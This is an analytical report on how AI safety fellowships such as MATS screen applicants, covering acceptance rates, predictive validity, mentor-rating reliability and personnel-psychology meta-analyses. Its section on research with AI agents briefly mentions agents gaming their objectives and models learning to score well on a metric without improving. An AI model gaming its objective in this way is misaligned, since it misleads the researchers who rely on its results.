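# Selecting Promising Alignment Researchers When Applicants Can Use Language Models

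## What AI safety programs select for, and how a screening method is judged

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment, one of its main branches, tries to make such systems pursue the aims that people intend. The AI safety field does much of its recruiting through research fellowships, in which people at or near the start of a research career spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher, the mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a 12-week fellowship, reports 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a four-month program that has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 35% of the fellows in its past cohorts later joined the company full time.

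Each place at MATS is expensive. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, plus housing and travel, and technical fellows can draw up to $16,000 a month for computing. A fellow who uses the whole computing budget costs more than $60,000 over the twelve weeks, excluding housing and travel. Mentors' time is also limited. MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026, and tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. It is selective about mentors too. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that year, and the cohort had 57 mentors. A badly chosen fellow therefore uses mentoring hours that the program worked to secure, and takes a place that another applicant could have had.

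Choosing well is hard because most applicants have done little research yet. They don't have the ten years of papers that a university can read when it appoints a professor, so the programs look for promise. MATS takes undergraduates, doctoral students and mid-career engineers, and Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. In 2023 MATS said it wanted technical ability, broad knowledge of the field, and "taste", meaning good judgment about research directions, including when to drop one. It now says that mentors look for evidence that a person learns quickly, does strong research and produces results. An application form shows very little of these qualities directly.

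### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

MATS is the running example here because its selection process is the best documented. It first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026; before that, each research group largely reviewed its own. About 2,200 people applied that round. They described their background and motivation and picked one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or technical governance. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, then graded these initial applications and screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum bar.

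In the second stage, a language model scored applicants' materials against written rubrics. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track, which 1,683 of the applicants chose. Research skills made up 50% of the composite score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The technical execution score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also reduced the research skills score according to how far the applicant's experience was from the work they applied for. Adjacent experience counted at 85% and distant experience at 60%, so a top score of 4 from a distant field counted as 2.4.

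Roughly the top 600 went on to the third stage, where they applied to streams, which are research agendas under one or more mentors. Each stream's applicants were reviewed and ranked, and at least one stream's ranking included 189 people. About 120 received offers and about 63 were waitlisted.

The figure of 600 is rough. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts 791 empirical-track applicants in the third stage. Part of the difference comes from applicants who advanced by special routes. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 advanced because their coding score was in the top tenth, and another 133 because a language model had recommended them for particular streams.

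The MATS selection analysis (2026) is the source of all these details. It contains 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of the five MATS cohorts numbered 6.0 to 10.0. It names no author and is hosted at a generic address rather than on MATS's own website, and MATS does not appear to have announced or discussed it. It appears to be an internal working document, since the data are anonymised, the recommendations concern the autumn 2026 round, and the notes on method refer to a type of file that holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Given that reference, a language model probably did a good part of the work. The most important samples are small. Mentors' ratings can be compared with coding scores for only 57, 70 and 71 fellows in three cohorts, and there were no ratings yet for summer 2026. A pattern therefore deserves some trust if it recurs in several cohorts, but little if it appears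 in only one.

### How few get in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% counts everyone who entered the first stage; among people who completed every stage in 2025, about 7% got in. The summer 2026 numbers imply a rate of about 5.5% of all applicants, so the decline had at least paused. There were 120 places that summer, up from 98 the year before.

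Other full-time programs are about as hard to enter. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London with about 25 fellows, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programs accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and unpaid and accepts a far larger share. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in fall 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), gives an overall rate of around 18% for that round in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. Anthropic does not appear to publish an acceptance rate for its fellows, and neither does Constellation, the Berkeley research center that runs the Astra fellowship.

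### The vocabulary of selection

Personnel psychology, the branch of psychology that studies hiring, has standard terms for evaluating screening methods. The *criterion* is the measure of later performance the method should predict. For a fellowship, it might be the mentor's rating at the end of the program. *Predictive validity* is the correlation between the score at application and the criterion. A correlation of 0 means the score has no linear relationship with later performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

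Evidence that a screening method is valid has to come from what people do after admission, because admission is the program's own decision. A test may predict admission only because the selectors looked at the test, or at something correlated with it. One example is a coding test from the company CodeSignal, which MATS has used for several years. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in. Among the fellows admitted, however, the correlation between the coding score and the mentors' overall rating was −.11, −.18 and .02 in three successive cohorts.

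A *work sample* is a test in which the applicant does a piece of the job, or something close to it. In Astra's research assessment, for example, applicants receive a research topic and have five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation, according to yeedrag. A coding test covers little of a researcher's job beyond coding.

The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants whom the program accepts. For MATS in summer 2026, it was 120 out of 2,200, or about 5.5%. The same test is more useful to a program with a lower selection ratio.

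### Why a modest correlation is still worth having

Validities in hiring are usually well below .5, which sounds discouraging. What they are worth follows from a short formula. With both quantities in standard deviations from the average applicant,

average performance of those chosen = validity × average score of those chosen.

If the validity is .33, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above the mean will, on average, perform .33 standard deviations above the mean. The same proportion applies to the average of any group chosen on the score. If scores follow a bell curve, the top group's average score, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the selection ratio. Taking 120 of 2,200 applicants gives a selection ratio of .0545 and a cut-off of 1.60 standard deviations above the mean. The curve's height there is .110, so the group's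 average score is .110 divided by .0545, or about 2.0.

A validity of .33 therefore yields fellows who perform about 0.67 standard deviations better than fellows chosen at random, and a validity of .19 yields about 0.38. Both validities are within the range that personnel psychologists report for common hiring methods. The table shows the same calculation for other selection ratios.

| Selection ratio | Average score of those chosen | Gain at validity .19 | Gain at validity .33 |
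|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (MATS, summer 2022) | 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 18% (SPAR, fall 2025) | 1.46 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 5.5% (MATS, summer 2026) | 2.02 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 3% (Pivotal) | 2.27 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

A method with validity .19 gains slightly more at the summer 2026 ratio than a method with validity .33 gains at the summer 2022 ratio. By this arithmetic, growth in the number of applicants helped MATS as much as a much better test would have, provided that later applicants were on average as good as earlier ones.

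The top tenth of the 2,200 applicants, ranked by how well they would perform as fellows, is 220 people. A lottery for 120 places would pick about 12 of them, a method with validity .19 about 22, and one with validity .33 about 31. That is a large improvement for the program, and it is why a better screening method is worth real effort. Even with the better method, though, the program would turn away nearly 190 of the 220. The forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls people who would have been a good fit but for whom there was no room "near misses". On these numbers, they outnumber the 120 people admitted.

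The formula gives an upper limit for a single score. It assumes that the program admits applicants strictly in order of score and that everyone accepts their offer. But MATS used several stages, admitted some people through other routes, and left the final decision to mentors with different needs.

### Why validity is hard to see from inside a program

A program can usually compare scores with later performance only for the people it accepted. Their scores vary much less than those of the whole applicant pool, which weakens the correlation, an effect called *range restriction*. For example, height greatly improves a person's chances of reaching a professional basketball league, but it is a much weaker predictor of who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

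The effect is large at these selection ratios. Suppose a score correlates .33 with performance among all 2,200 applicants, and the program takes the top 120 on that score alone. Scores among those 120 are only about 38% as spread out as in the whole pool, and the correlation falls to about .13. With 120 people, chance alone commonly moves a correlation by .09 in either direction. A program that looked only at its own fellows could easily conclude that a useful test was worthless.

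The coding test's near-zero correlations come from fellows only, so they understate any validity the test has among applicants. But MATS did not select on the coding score alone, so the restriction is milder than in the example. Three cohorts without a clearly positive result are still evidence against the test.

The MATS analysis often reports a different statistic, the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the composite score, MATS counts an applicant as a success if at least one stream ranked them, whether or not they received an offer. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants in the third stage, the AUC was 0.68, meaning that the ranked applicant had the higher composite score in 68% of pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant.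 This corresponds to a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation between the two groups' average scores.

Across all 1,683 empirical-track applicants, the AUC was .82. The composite decided who reached the third stage, and streams hardly ever ranked anyone it had kept out, so the score helped produce the outcome it was meant to predict. Range restriction therefore does not explain the whole difference between the two AUCs, and the lower one is the fairer test. Even the lower figure measures agreement with mentors' choices at admission, not the quality of the research that followed.

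### What a language model can do in the length of an application task

All this arithmetic takes for granted that the score describes the applicant. Whether it does depends partly on how long the tasks are and on what a language model can finish in that time. The tasks are short. Yeedrag spent two hours on MATS's coding test and three on a written work test that asked for a research proposal, then seven hours on work tests for Astra besides its five-hour research assessment. Applying to seven programs took about 61 hours in all, which is reason enough for an applicant to want help. (MATS forbids language models in applications unless a particular test allows them.)

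METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, measured in August 2025. By early 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking that number literally, since there are few very long tasks to test on. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Every task that yeedrag timed is shorter than the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since. A tight deadline also offers little protection, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they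 complete.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the result as a whole. A coding test resembles METR's tasks more closely than a research proposal read by a mentor does. METR also cautions that its time horizons reflect what a newcomer could do in that time, without the background knowledge a professional has on a familiar project. This is a good reason to discount the time horizons for most jobs, but a weaker one for application tasks, because applicants are also new to the project and the instructions written for them give a language model most of what it needs.

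## Choosing the measure of later research quality

To test whether a screening method is predictive, a program must first choose what it should predict. MATS's coding test seemed to have almost no value for predicting mentors' ratings of fellows, but that result is informative only to the extent that the ratings reflect research quality. Programs ultimately want to know how much a fellow's research will reduce the risks from AI. No one can measure that directly, so they use mentors' ratings, graded research plans, publications and later jobs instead. The ratings and plans are available within the program's twelve weeks, while publications and careers take years.

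### Mentor ratings

A mentor sees a fellow's work every week, including the dead ends that never reach a paper. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* defines the composite mentor rating as the mean of scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to check whether the four scores carry separate information. The method finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation among fellows as possible. That sum would account for about 25% of the variance if the four scores were unrelated and all of it if they were identical. It accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, each with between 76 and 106 rated fellows, and all four scores contributed about equally. Shares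 that large imply that the scores correlate with one another at roughly .5 to .6 on average.

MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every score. That is probably part of the explanation, since there is no obvious reason for technical skill and commitment to the mission to go together so closely. But people who are good at one part of research are often good at the others, so accurate ratings would show the same pattern. Comparing two mentors' scores for the same fellow could help settle this. If the scores measure distinct qualities, one mentor's score for research execution should match the other's score for research execution better than it matches the other's score for mission alignment. Some fellows had more than one evaluation, but MATS averaged these and does not report how well they agreed.

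The ratings are also bunched together. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the cohort averages range from 7.2 to 7.5, and the middle half of cohort 8.0 scored between 6.6 and 7.75. Ratings this close together can identify a fellow who struggled, but they do little to distinguish an exceptional fellow from a good one. This matters if impact is very uneven. In a discussion of the summer 2023 program, a member of the MATS team found it plausible that one to five scholars accounted for most of its impact.

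### What an unreliable rating does to a validity

The reliability of a rating is the correlation between two raters' independent scores for the same people. For supervisors' ratings in ordinary jobs, an older meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put the average at .52 for overall performance. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples, uses a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating, and found an average of .65. Reliability was .57 for managers and .68 for other staff, and the researchers advise using a value from the job in question rather than the overall average.

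Random error in the criterion lowers every correlation with it, by a known amount:

observed validity = true validity × √(reliability of the criterion).

Suppose a test has a true validity of .40 and the mentors' ratings have a reliability of .50. The program will observe a validity of about .28, which is .40 multiplied by the square root of .50. If it also admits only the top 5.5% on that test, range restriction lowers the observed validity to about .11 among the fellows, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a cohort of 100.

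The .50 is an assumption, since MATS gives no figure. It is lower than the recent estimates for supervisors because a mentor has only twelve weeks to form a view. One mentor's four scores have an internal consistency of about .8 by the usual formula, but using that figure instead would be a mistake because it measures one person's consistency, and a halo effect would raise it.

Researchers often estimate the true validity by dividing the observed validity by the square root of the reliability, so the result depends on the reliability they assume. An observed validity of .28 becomes .39 with the older reliability estimate of .52, and .35 with the newer one of .65. Published validities that were corrected with the older estimate would therefore fall by about a tenth if they were corrected with the newer one.

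A program can also reduce the error itself. If one mentor's rating has a reliability of .50, the average of two independent ratings has a reliability of .67, and the test with a true validity of .40 would then show a validity of .33 instead of .28. Adding a second rater is probably the cheapest improvement for a program that wants to learn from its own data. But it won't reduce errors that the raters share. If mentors generally overrate confident speakers, two of them will make the same mistake, and the formula will count their agreement as reliability.

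### Graded research plans

MATS also has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. The plan shows whether the fellow can choose a problem and explain why it matters, which a mentor who assigned the project may never find out. The grade is available early, and someone other than the fellow's mentor can give it.

The grades have little connection with MATS's other measures. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials stand for the two versions of the plan) reports that the grades' rank correlation with mentors' ratings was .23 in cohort 7.0, .11 in 8.0 and .06 in 9.0, with 72 to 98 fellows each time. Only the first is clearly larger than chance would produce. Correlations with later publications were between −.04 and .08. MATS describes these as modest but generally positive, which overstates them.

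Noise alone probably doesn't explain the correlation of .11. If plans and ratings measured the same quality, each with a reliability of .50, they should correlate at about .50. For random error in the plan grades to lower that to .11, the grades' reliability would have to be about .02. The grades may instead measure something else. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* raises the possibility that the newest rubric captures the program's impact rather than the researcher's quality. The rubric changed between cohorts, and that change alone may explain the decline from .23 to .06.

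But experienced researchers disagree a great deal about proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score 135 proposals written by a language model. When they worked alone, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Agreement was 49% across all the revised judgments and 68% across those in which the researcher reported strong confidence. If the scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about .09 between two raters, and 68% to about .54.

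Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, an error that discussion can fix. In another 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The proposals had all come from the same model and passed the same filters, so they were probably harder to tell apart than fellows' plans. When a confident rater scored one proposal at least two points higher on the five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, although this rests on fewer than 20 comparisons. A program that relies on graded plans should have several people grade each one, and shouldn't give small differences much weight.

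### Publications and citations

People outside the program can read and judge a publication, but it also depends heavily on the mentor, the project and the co-authors. The main drawback is that publishing takes time. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of the 33 fellows in cohort 6.1 had at least one publication, compared with 12 of the 87 in cohort 9.0. Alumni of cohort 6.0 had about two years to publish, while those of cohort 9.0 had about six months.

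That comparison exaggerates even the effect of time. The cohorts ending in .1 appear to be extensions, in which some fellows continued their projects after the main program. MATS counts each person only in their latest cohort, so the 33 people in 6.1 were probably those whose work was going well enough to continue. Adding each extension to its main cohort gives a fairer comparison.

| Cohorts | Fellows | With a publication | Share |
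|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 5.1 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6.0 and 6.1 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The share of fellows who have published levels off at around three-quarters among the older cohorts, so most fellows who are going to publish seem to do so within two years. Citations take longer to accumulate, averaging between 33 and 46 in the four oldest groups and about 2 in cohort 9.0. A program could compare fellows fairly by counting publications at a fixed interval, say 24 months after each cohort ends. But in the two years after cohort 6.0, MATS selected four more main cohorts and changed its selection process, so the results would have come too late to guide those decisions.

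Counting publications also gives equal weight to very different kinds of work. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2024, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety work first appears. 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, so a publication is partly evidence of the program's effect.

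### Later jobs in the field

The outcome that programs advertise most is whether alumni stay in AI safety. This matters to anyone who funds a fellowship to enlarge the field, but it is a crude measure of research quality because an outstanding researcher and a barely adequate one count the same.

The evidence also depends on who replies. The 2024 survey covered MATS's first four programs, and 72 people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Independent work is a weaker signal because no employer has chosen the researcher. The true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it further.

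A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS gives no response rate and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its employment figures are also inconsistent. The share working at AI safety organizations is 50–80% or more in the text but 83–100% in the table, depending on the cohort. The table also lists all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 as working at frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) and 94% as working at AI safety organizations, so some employers may have been counted in both categories.

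Using LinkedIn profiles to track alumni avoids survey nonresponse, but people who have left the field may be less likely to list the fellowship. Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found about 80% of alumni still in AI safety. He had no formal definition of working in the field, judged the cases quickly, and calls the result directional.

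Another weakness of using jobs as the criterion is that employers look at much the same evidence as the program did. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, and 21 with providing a reference from their mentor. A screening method that favors impressive résumés could therefore predict later jobs without finding better researchers.

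### When fellows do research with AI agents

All four measures now apply to work that people do with language models. The *TASTE* study, whose first author was in Anthropic's fellowship, is an example. Baig and colleagues used Claude and GPT models to write the code for their experiments and analysis, search the literature and draft text. They designed the study and collected the human judgments themselves.

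How much this adds is uncertain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. On one version of the value question, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. These figures may be too high. Participants in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Few of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is far from representative. But working with AI is a well-established habit. In February 2026 METR reported that its newer experiment had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to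 take part if it meant working without AI.

If agents do more of the coding and experiments, people's work should shift toward choosing problems and judging results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues this for the early stages of automation, and says that people will still have to judge whether a finding holds outside the experiment and whether a model has improved or merely learned to score well on the metric. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), which concerns protocols for computer systems, describes a similar role for researchers that also includes inventing new abstractions.

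In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery. Their best methods could outperform the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and a single attempt. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas didn't help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, reports that people were still pivotal when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. These results are compatible because agents in the first study could test methods against a measure of success that researchers had fixed in advance, whereas creating a benchmark means inventing the measure. Judging proposals in *TASTE* is closer to creating a benchmark, and there the best model matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time,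 compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

This is a fair argument for rewriting the criterion now. A program that rates fellows on unaided coding would select for work that few of them will do, and it would miss people who code slowly but notice when an agent's impressive result is an artifact. Mentors' ratings have already changed although the form is the same, because mentors in 2026 rate what fellows and their agents produce together.

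However, the division of labor between researchers and agents is changing quickly, and a criterion based on today's division may be out of date before the first cohort publishes. Unaided skill may also matter indirectly, since someone has to check the agents' work. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at finding where an agent has gamed its objective, and a fellow who can't read the code may not find it either. The largest difficulty is measurement. If a program replaced mentors' ratings with one reader's opinion of a fellow's chosen problem, and that opinion were as unreliable as the individual judgments in *TASTE*, a test with a true validity of .40 would show a validity of about .12.

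For now, the program should keep the overall mentor rating as the main criterion, tell mentors to rate the work as the fellow actually does it, with AI, and collect separate ratings of how well the fellow chooses problems and handles results. If mentors gave these two ratings as well, their overall impression of the fellow would probably influence them. The ratings should instead come from at least two other people, who read the fellow's work without knowing the application scores or the mentor's rating. If those readers can't agree with one another, the program isn't yet ready to select applicants for their judgment.

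## What personnel psychology has found about each method

Mentors' ratings resemble the supervisors' ratings of overall performance that psychologists have used as the criterion in most studies of hiring. A fellowship with 100 fellows per cohort can therefore use far more evidence than it could collect itself. Most of that evidence is in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and can cover tens of thousands of people.

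For more than twenty years the standard summary was *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (1998), in which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter compared 19 methods. They estimated validity at .54 for work samples and .51 for both structured interviews and cognitive ability tests. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. A cognitive ability test measures general reasoning.

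Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that most accepted validity figures were too high. They put work samples at .33, structured interviews at .42 and cognitive ability tests at .31. At MATS's summer 2026 selection ratio, a work sample with a validity of .54 would select fellows who average about 1.09 standard deviations better than randomly chosen applicants, compared with 0.67 for one with a validity of .33.

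### How the old figures came to be too high

A correlation from a workplace study usually understates a method's validity, so meta-analysts correct it twice. They correct first for unreliable ratings and then for range restriction. The second correction needs a ratio called U, which is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. If r is the correlation after the first correction, then

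corrected validity = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²).

Hunter's figure for cognitive ability began as an average correlation of .28. Hunter corrected it for unreliable ratings by assuming a reliability of .60, which raised it to .36, and then for range restriction by using a U of 1.5, which raised it to .51. (With these rounded numbers the formula gives .50.) The second correction added nearly twice as much as the first.

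Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the values of U that meta-analysts put into it. In a *predictive* study, the employer tests applicants and later compares their scores with the performance of those it hired, so researchers can calculate U directly. In a *concurrent* study, the employer tests its current staff, and nobody knows how widely the original applicants' scores would have varied. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimate in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent. Meta-analysts typically took the average U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied that average to all the other studies.

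That would be reasonable if hiring had narrowed the range equally in both kinds of study. But the staff in a concurrent study got their jobs before the study began, usually on some other basis. Their scores on the new test vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the test overlaps with whatever the employer used at the time. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 1,

standard deviation among staff = √(1 − c² × (1 − s²)),

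where c is the correlation between the new test and the old hiring method, and s is the standard deviation that remains on the old method after hiring. Suppose an employer hired the top half of its applicants. If it used the test itself, c is 1, s is .60 and U is 1.67. If it used an interview that correlates .5 with the test, the standard deviation among staff is .92 and U is only 1.09. Sackett and colleagues found no two different types of hiring method that correlate much above .5, so they consider a large U implausible for most concurrent studies.

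A 1994 meta-analysis of interview research by McDaniel and colleagues had values of U for 14 of its 245 studies. U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The 14 values averaged 1.47, and applying that average to all the studies raised the estimated validity of structured interviews from .37 to .51. In 2014, Huffcutt and colleagues assumed that the employers in their concurrent studies had hired 5% of applicants, and arrived at an estimate of .70.

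Some researchers have also calculated U from the share of applicants hired, assuming that the employer used only the one test. Sackett and colleagues checked this method on SAT scores at 174 American colleges. The average offer rate of 62% implied a U of 1.54, but the actual U was 1.2 because colleges also consider other things.

A fellowship could easily make the same mistake. An acceptance rate of 5.5% implies a U of about 2.7, which would turn an observed correlation of .10 into .26. A program that tests all its applicants doesn't need to guess U, because it can calculate the standard deviation of their scores and compare it with that of its fellows.

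Some of the declines have other causes. Hunter calculated his U for cognitive ability by using the pooled scores of workers in many jobs in place of applicants' scores, a method Sackett and colleagues criticize separately. The figure for work samples fell because a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced a narrative review from 1974. All but one of the 54 studies were concurrent, and the meta-analysis did not correct for range restriction. The figure for experience fell from .18 to .07 because it had been based on time in the current job and is now based on relevant experience before hiring, which is what an applicant's résumé shows.

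### The revised figures

The table gives the methods closest to those that fellowships use. The last column is the average correlation before any correction.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Lower 80% credibility value | Uncorrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | .32 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | .31 |
| Biodata, scored from past data | .35 | .38 | .26 | .30 |
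| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | .26 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 (later .23) | .13 | .24 |
| Biodata, scored by judgment | – | .22 | .14 | .17 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | .13 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 | .06 |

A method's validity varies from one setting to another, and its credibility value is the validity it should exceed in about 90% of settings. Sackett and colleagues calculate this value by estimating the standard deviation of the true validities, after allowing for chance differences between samples, and subtracting 1.28 standard deviations from the mean. For structured interviews the standard deviation is .19, so the middle 80% of validities runs from .18 to .66. For work samples it is .09, and the range is .21 to .45.

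An organization that sets up a structured interview therefore takes more risk than the average validity of .42 suggests. If validities follow a bell curve, about one structured interview in nine is no more valid than the average unstructured one, and a randomly chosen structured interview would predict performance better than a randomly chosen work sample about two times in three. Sackett and colleagues suggest that an employer who wants to avoid a bad result should compare the methods' lower validity values as well as their means.

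An organization can control part of this variation. "Structured interviews" range from careful interviews based on an analysis of the job to hastily written lists of questions. Other sources, such as the type of job and what supervisors had in mind when they gave their ratings, are harder to change.

"Biodata" means a questionnaire about a person's past experiences and achievements. The figure of .38 is for questionnaires scored by weighting each answer according to how well it predicted performance in an earlier group. This requires a larger sample than a program with about 100 fellows per cohort has. An application form scored against a rubric is closer to biodata scored by judgment, for which the figure is .22.

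The .40 for job knowledge covers only tests written for the specific job. When a meta-analysis also included tests of unrelated knowledge, the uncorrected average correlation fell from .31 to .22. A general machine learning quiz may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on an AI governance project.

The lower figure for cognitive ability comes from a 2022 conference poster by Griebie and colleagues, which covered 113 studies conducted in this century. The average correlation was .16, or .23 after correction. Griebie and colleagues suggest that older studies came largely from manufacturing, and that performance now depends more on working with other people. If .23 is right, cognitive ability falls from fifth place to twelfth among the methods Sackett and colleagues compared.

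Sackett and colleagues mostly assumed a reliability of .60 for supervisors' ratings. With the more recent estimate of .65, most of the corrected figures would be about 4% lower. The figure for structured interviews would be .40, which is a much smaller change than the one from correcting U.

### Are the new figures too low?

Much of the criticism came from researchers who think the revision undervalues cognitive ability tests. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, argue that Sackett and colleagues reasoned about how much hiring should narrow the range of test scores without checking how much it had. Employers often validate tests that they already use, so the employees in a concurrent study may have been hired on their scores on the same test. Most of the evidence on cognitive ability comes from one American government test,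 the General Aptitude Test Battery, and its manual reports the standard deviation for every sample. Ones and Viswesvaran say a quick analysis of these data appears to confirm Hunter's U of 1.5.

Hunter compared the people in each job with the whole workforce, but applicants for a particular job are more alike than the workforce is. An earlier study by Sackett and Ostgaard found that the standard deviation of applicants' scores is about 10% smaller than the workforce's, and Ones and Viswesvaran would accept that adjustment. It lowers U from 1.5 to about 1.34, and the correlation of .36 then becomes about .46 instead of .51, which is still far above .31.

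Sackett and colleagues counter with a later set of 264 studies of the same test, conducted in the same way, in which U was only 1.06. They also calculate that for U to reach 1.5, employers would have had to, for example, hire one applicant in twenty using a method that correlated .8 with the test. Neither side explains why the earlier and later studies differ so much, and the figure for cognitive ability depends heavily on which set is more typical.

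In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object more broadly that when researchers don't know how much the range has narrowed, leaving the correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that the range hasn't narrowed at all. They cite evidence that the standard deviation among employees is typically around 70% of the applicants' for cognitive tests but over 90% for personality tests, so a single rule for every method will be wrong for some of them. They also see no convincing evidence that the range narrows less in concurrent studies than in predictive ones. They would take the standard deviation from applicants across the whole workforce and reduce it, because applicants to one job are more alike.

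In reply to an earlier critique, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), Sackett's group said they favor correcting for range restriction whenever the necessary information exists. Most meta-analyses lack that information because the original studies don't report how the employees got their jobs. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, the group maintains that the underestimate from not correcting is usually modest.

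A measure's validity may fall somewhat more among those hired than the change in the standard deviation of its scores suggests. People hired despite a poor result on one measure usually had something else in their favor, which weakens the correlation between that measure and performance among those hired. Suppose a test and another selection method each have a validity of .31 and correlate .30 with each other. If an employer uses the other method to hire the top half of applicants, the standard deviation of test scores among staff falls by only 3%, but the test's validity among them falls to about .27. If the employer hires only the top 5.5%, the test's validity falls to about .25.

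The revised figures are therefore probably slightly low. Sackett and colleagues tested their assumptions by combining the lower reliability of .52 with the largest amount of indirect range restriction they consider plausible on average. The estimates rose to .48 for structured interviews and .36 for both work samples and cognitive ability. The critics have a reasonable case that the figure for cognitive ability should be higher than .31, at least in the older data, but they have not shown that the old estimate of .51 was right. They say much less about interviews and work samples, which matter more to most fellowships.

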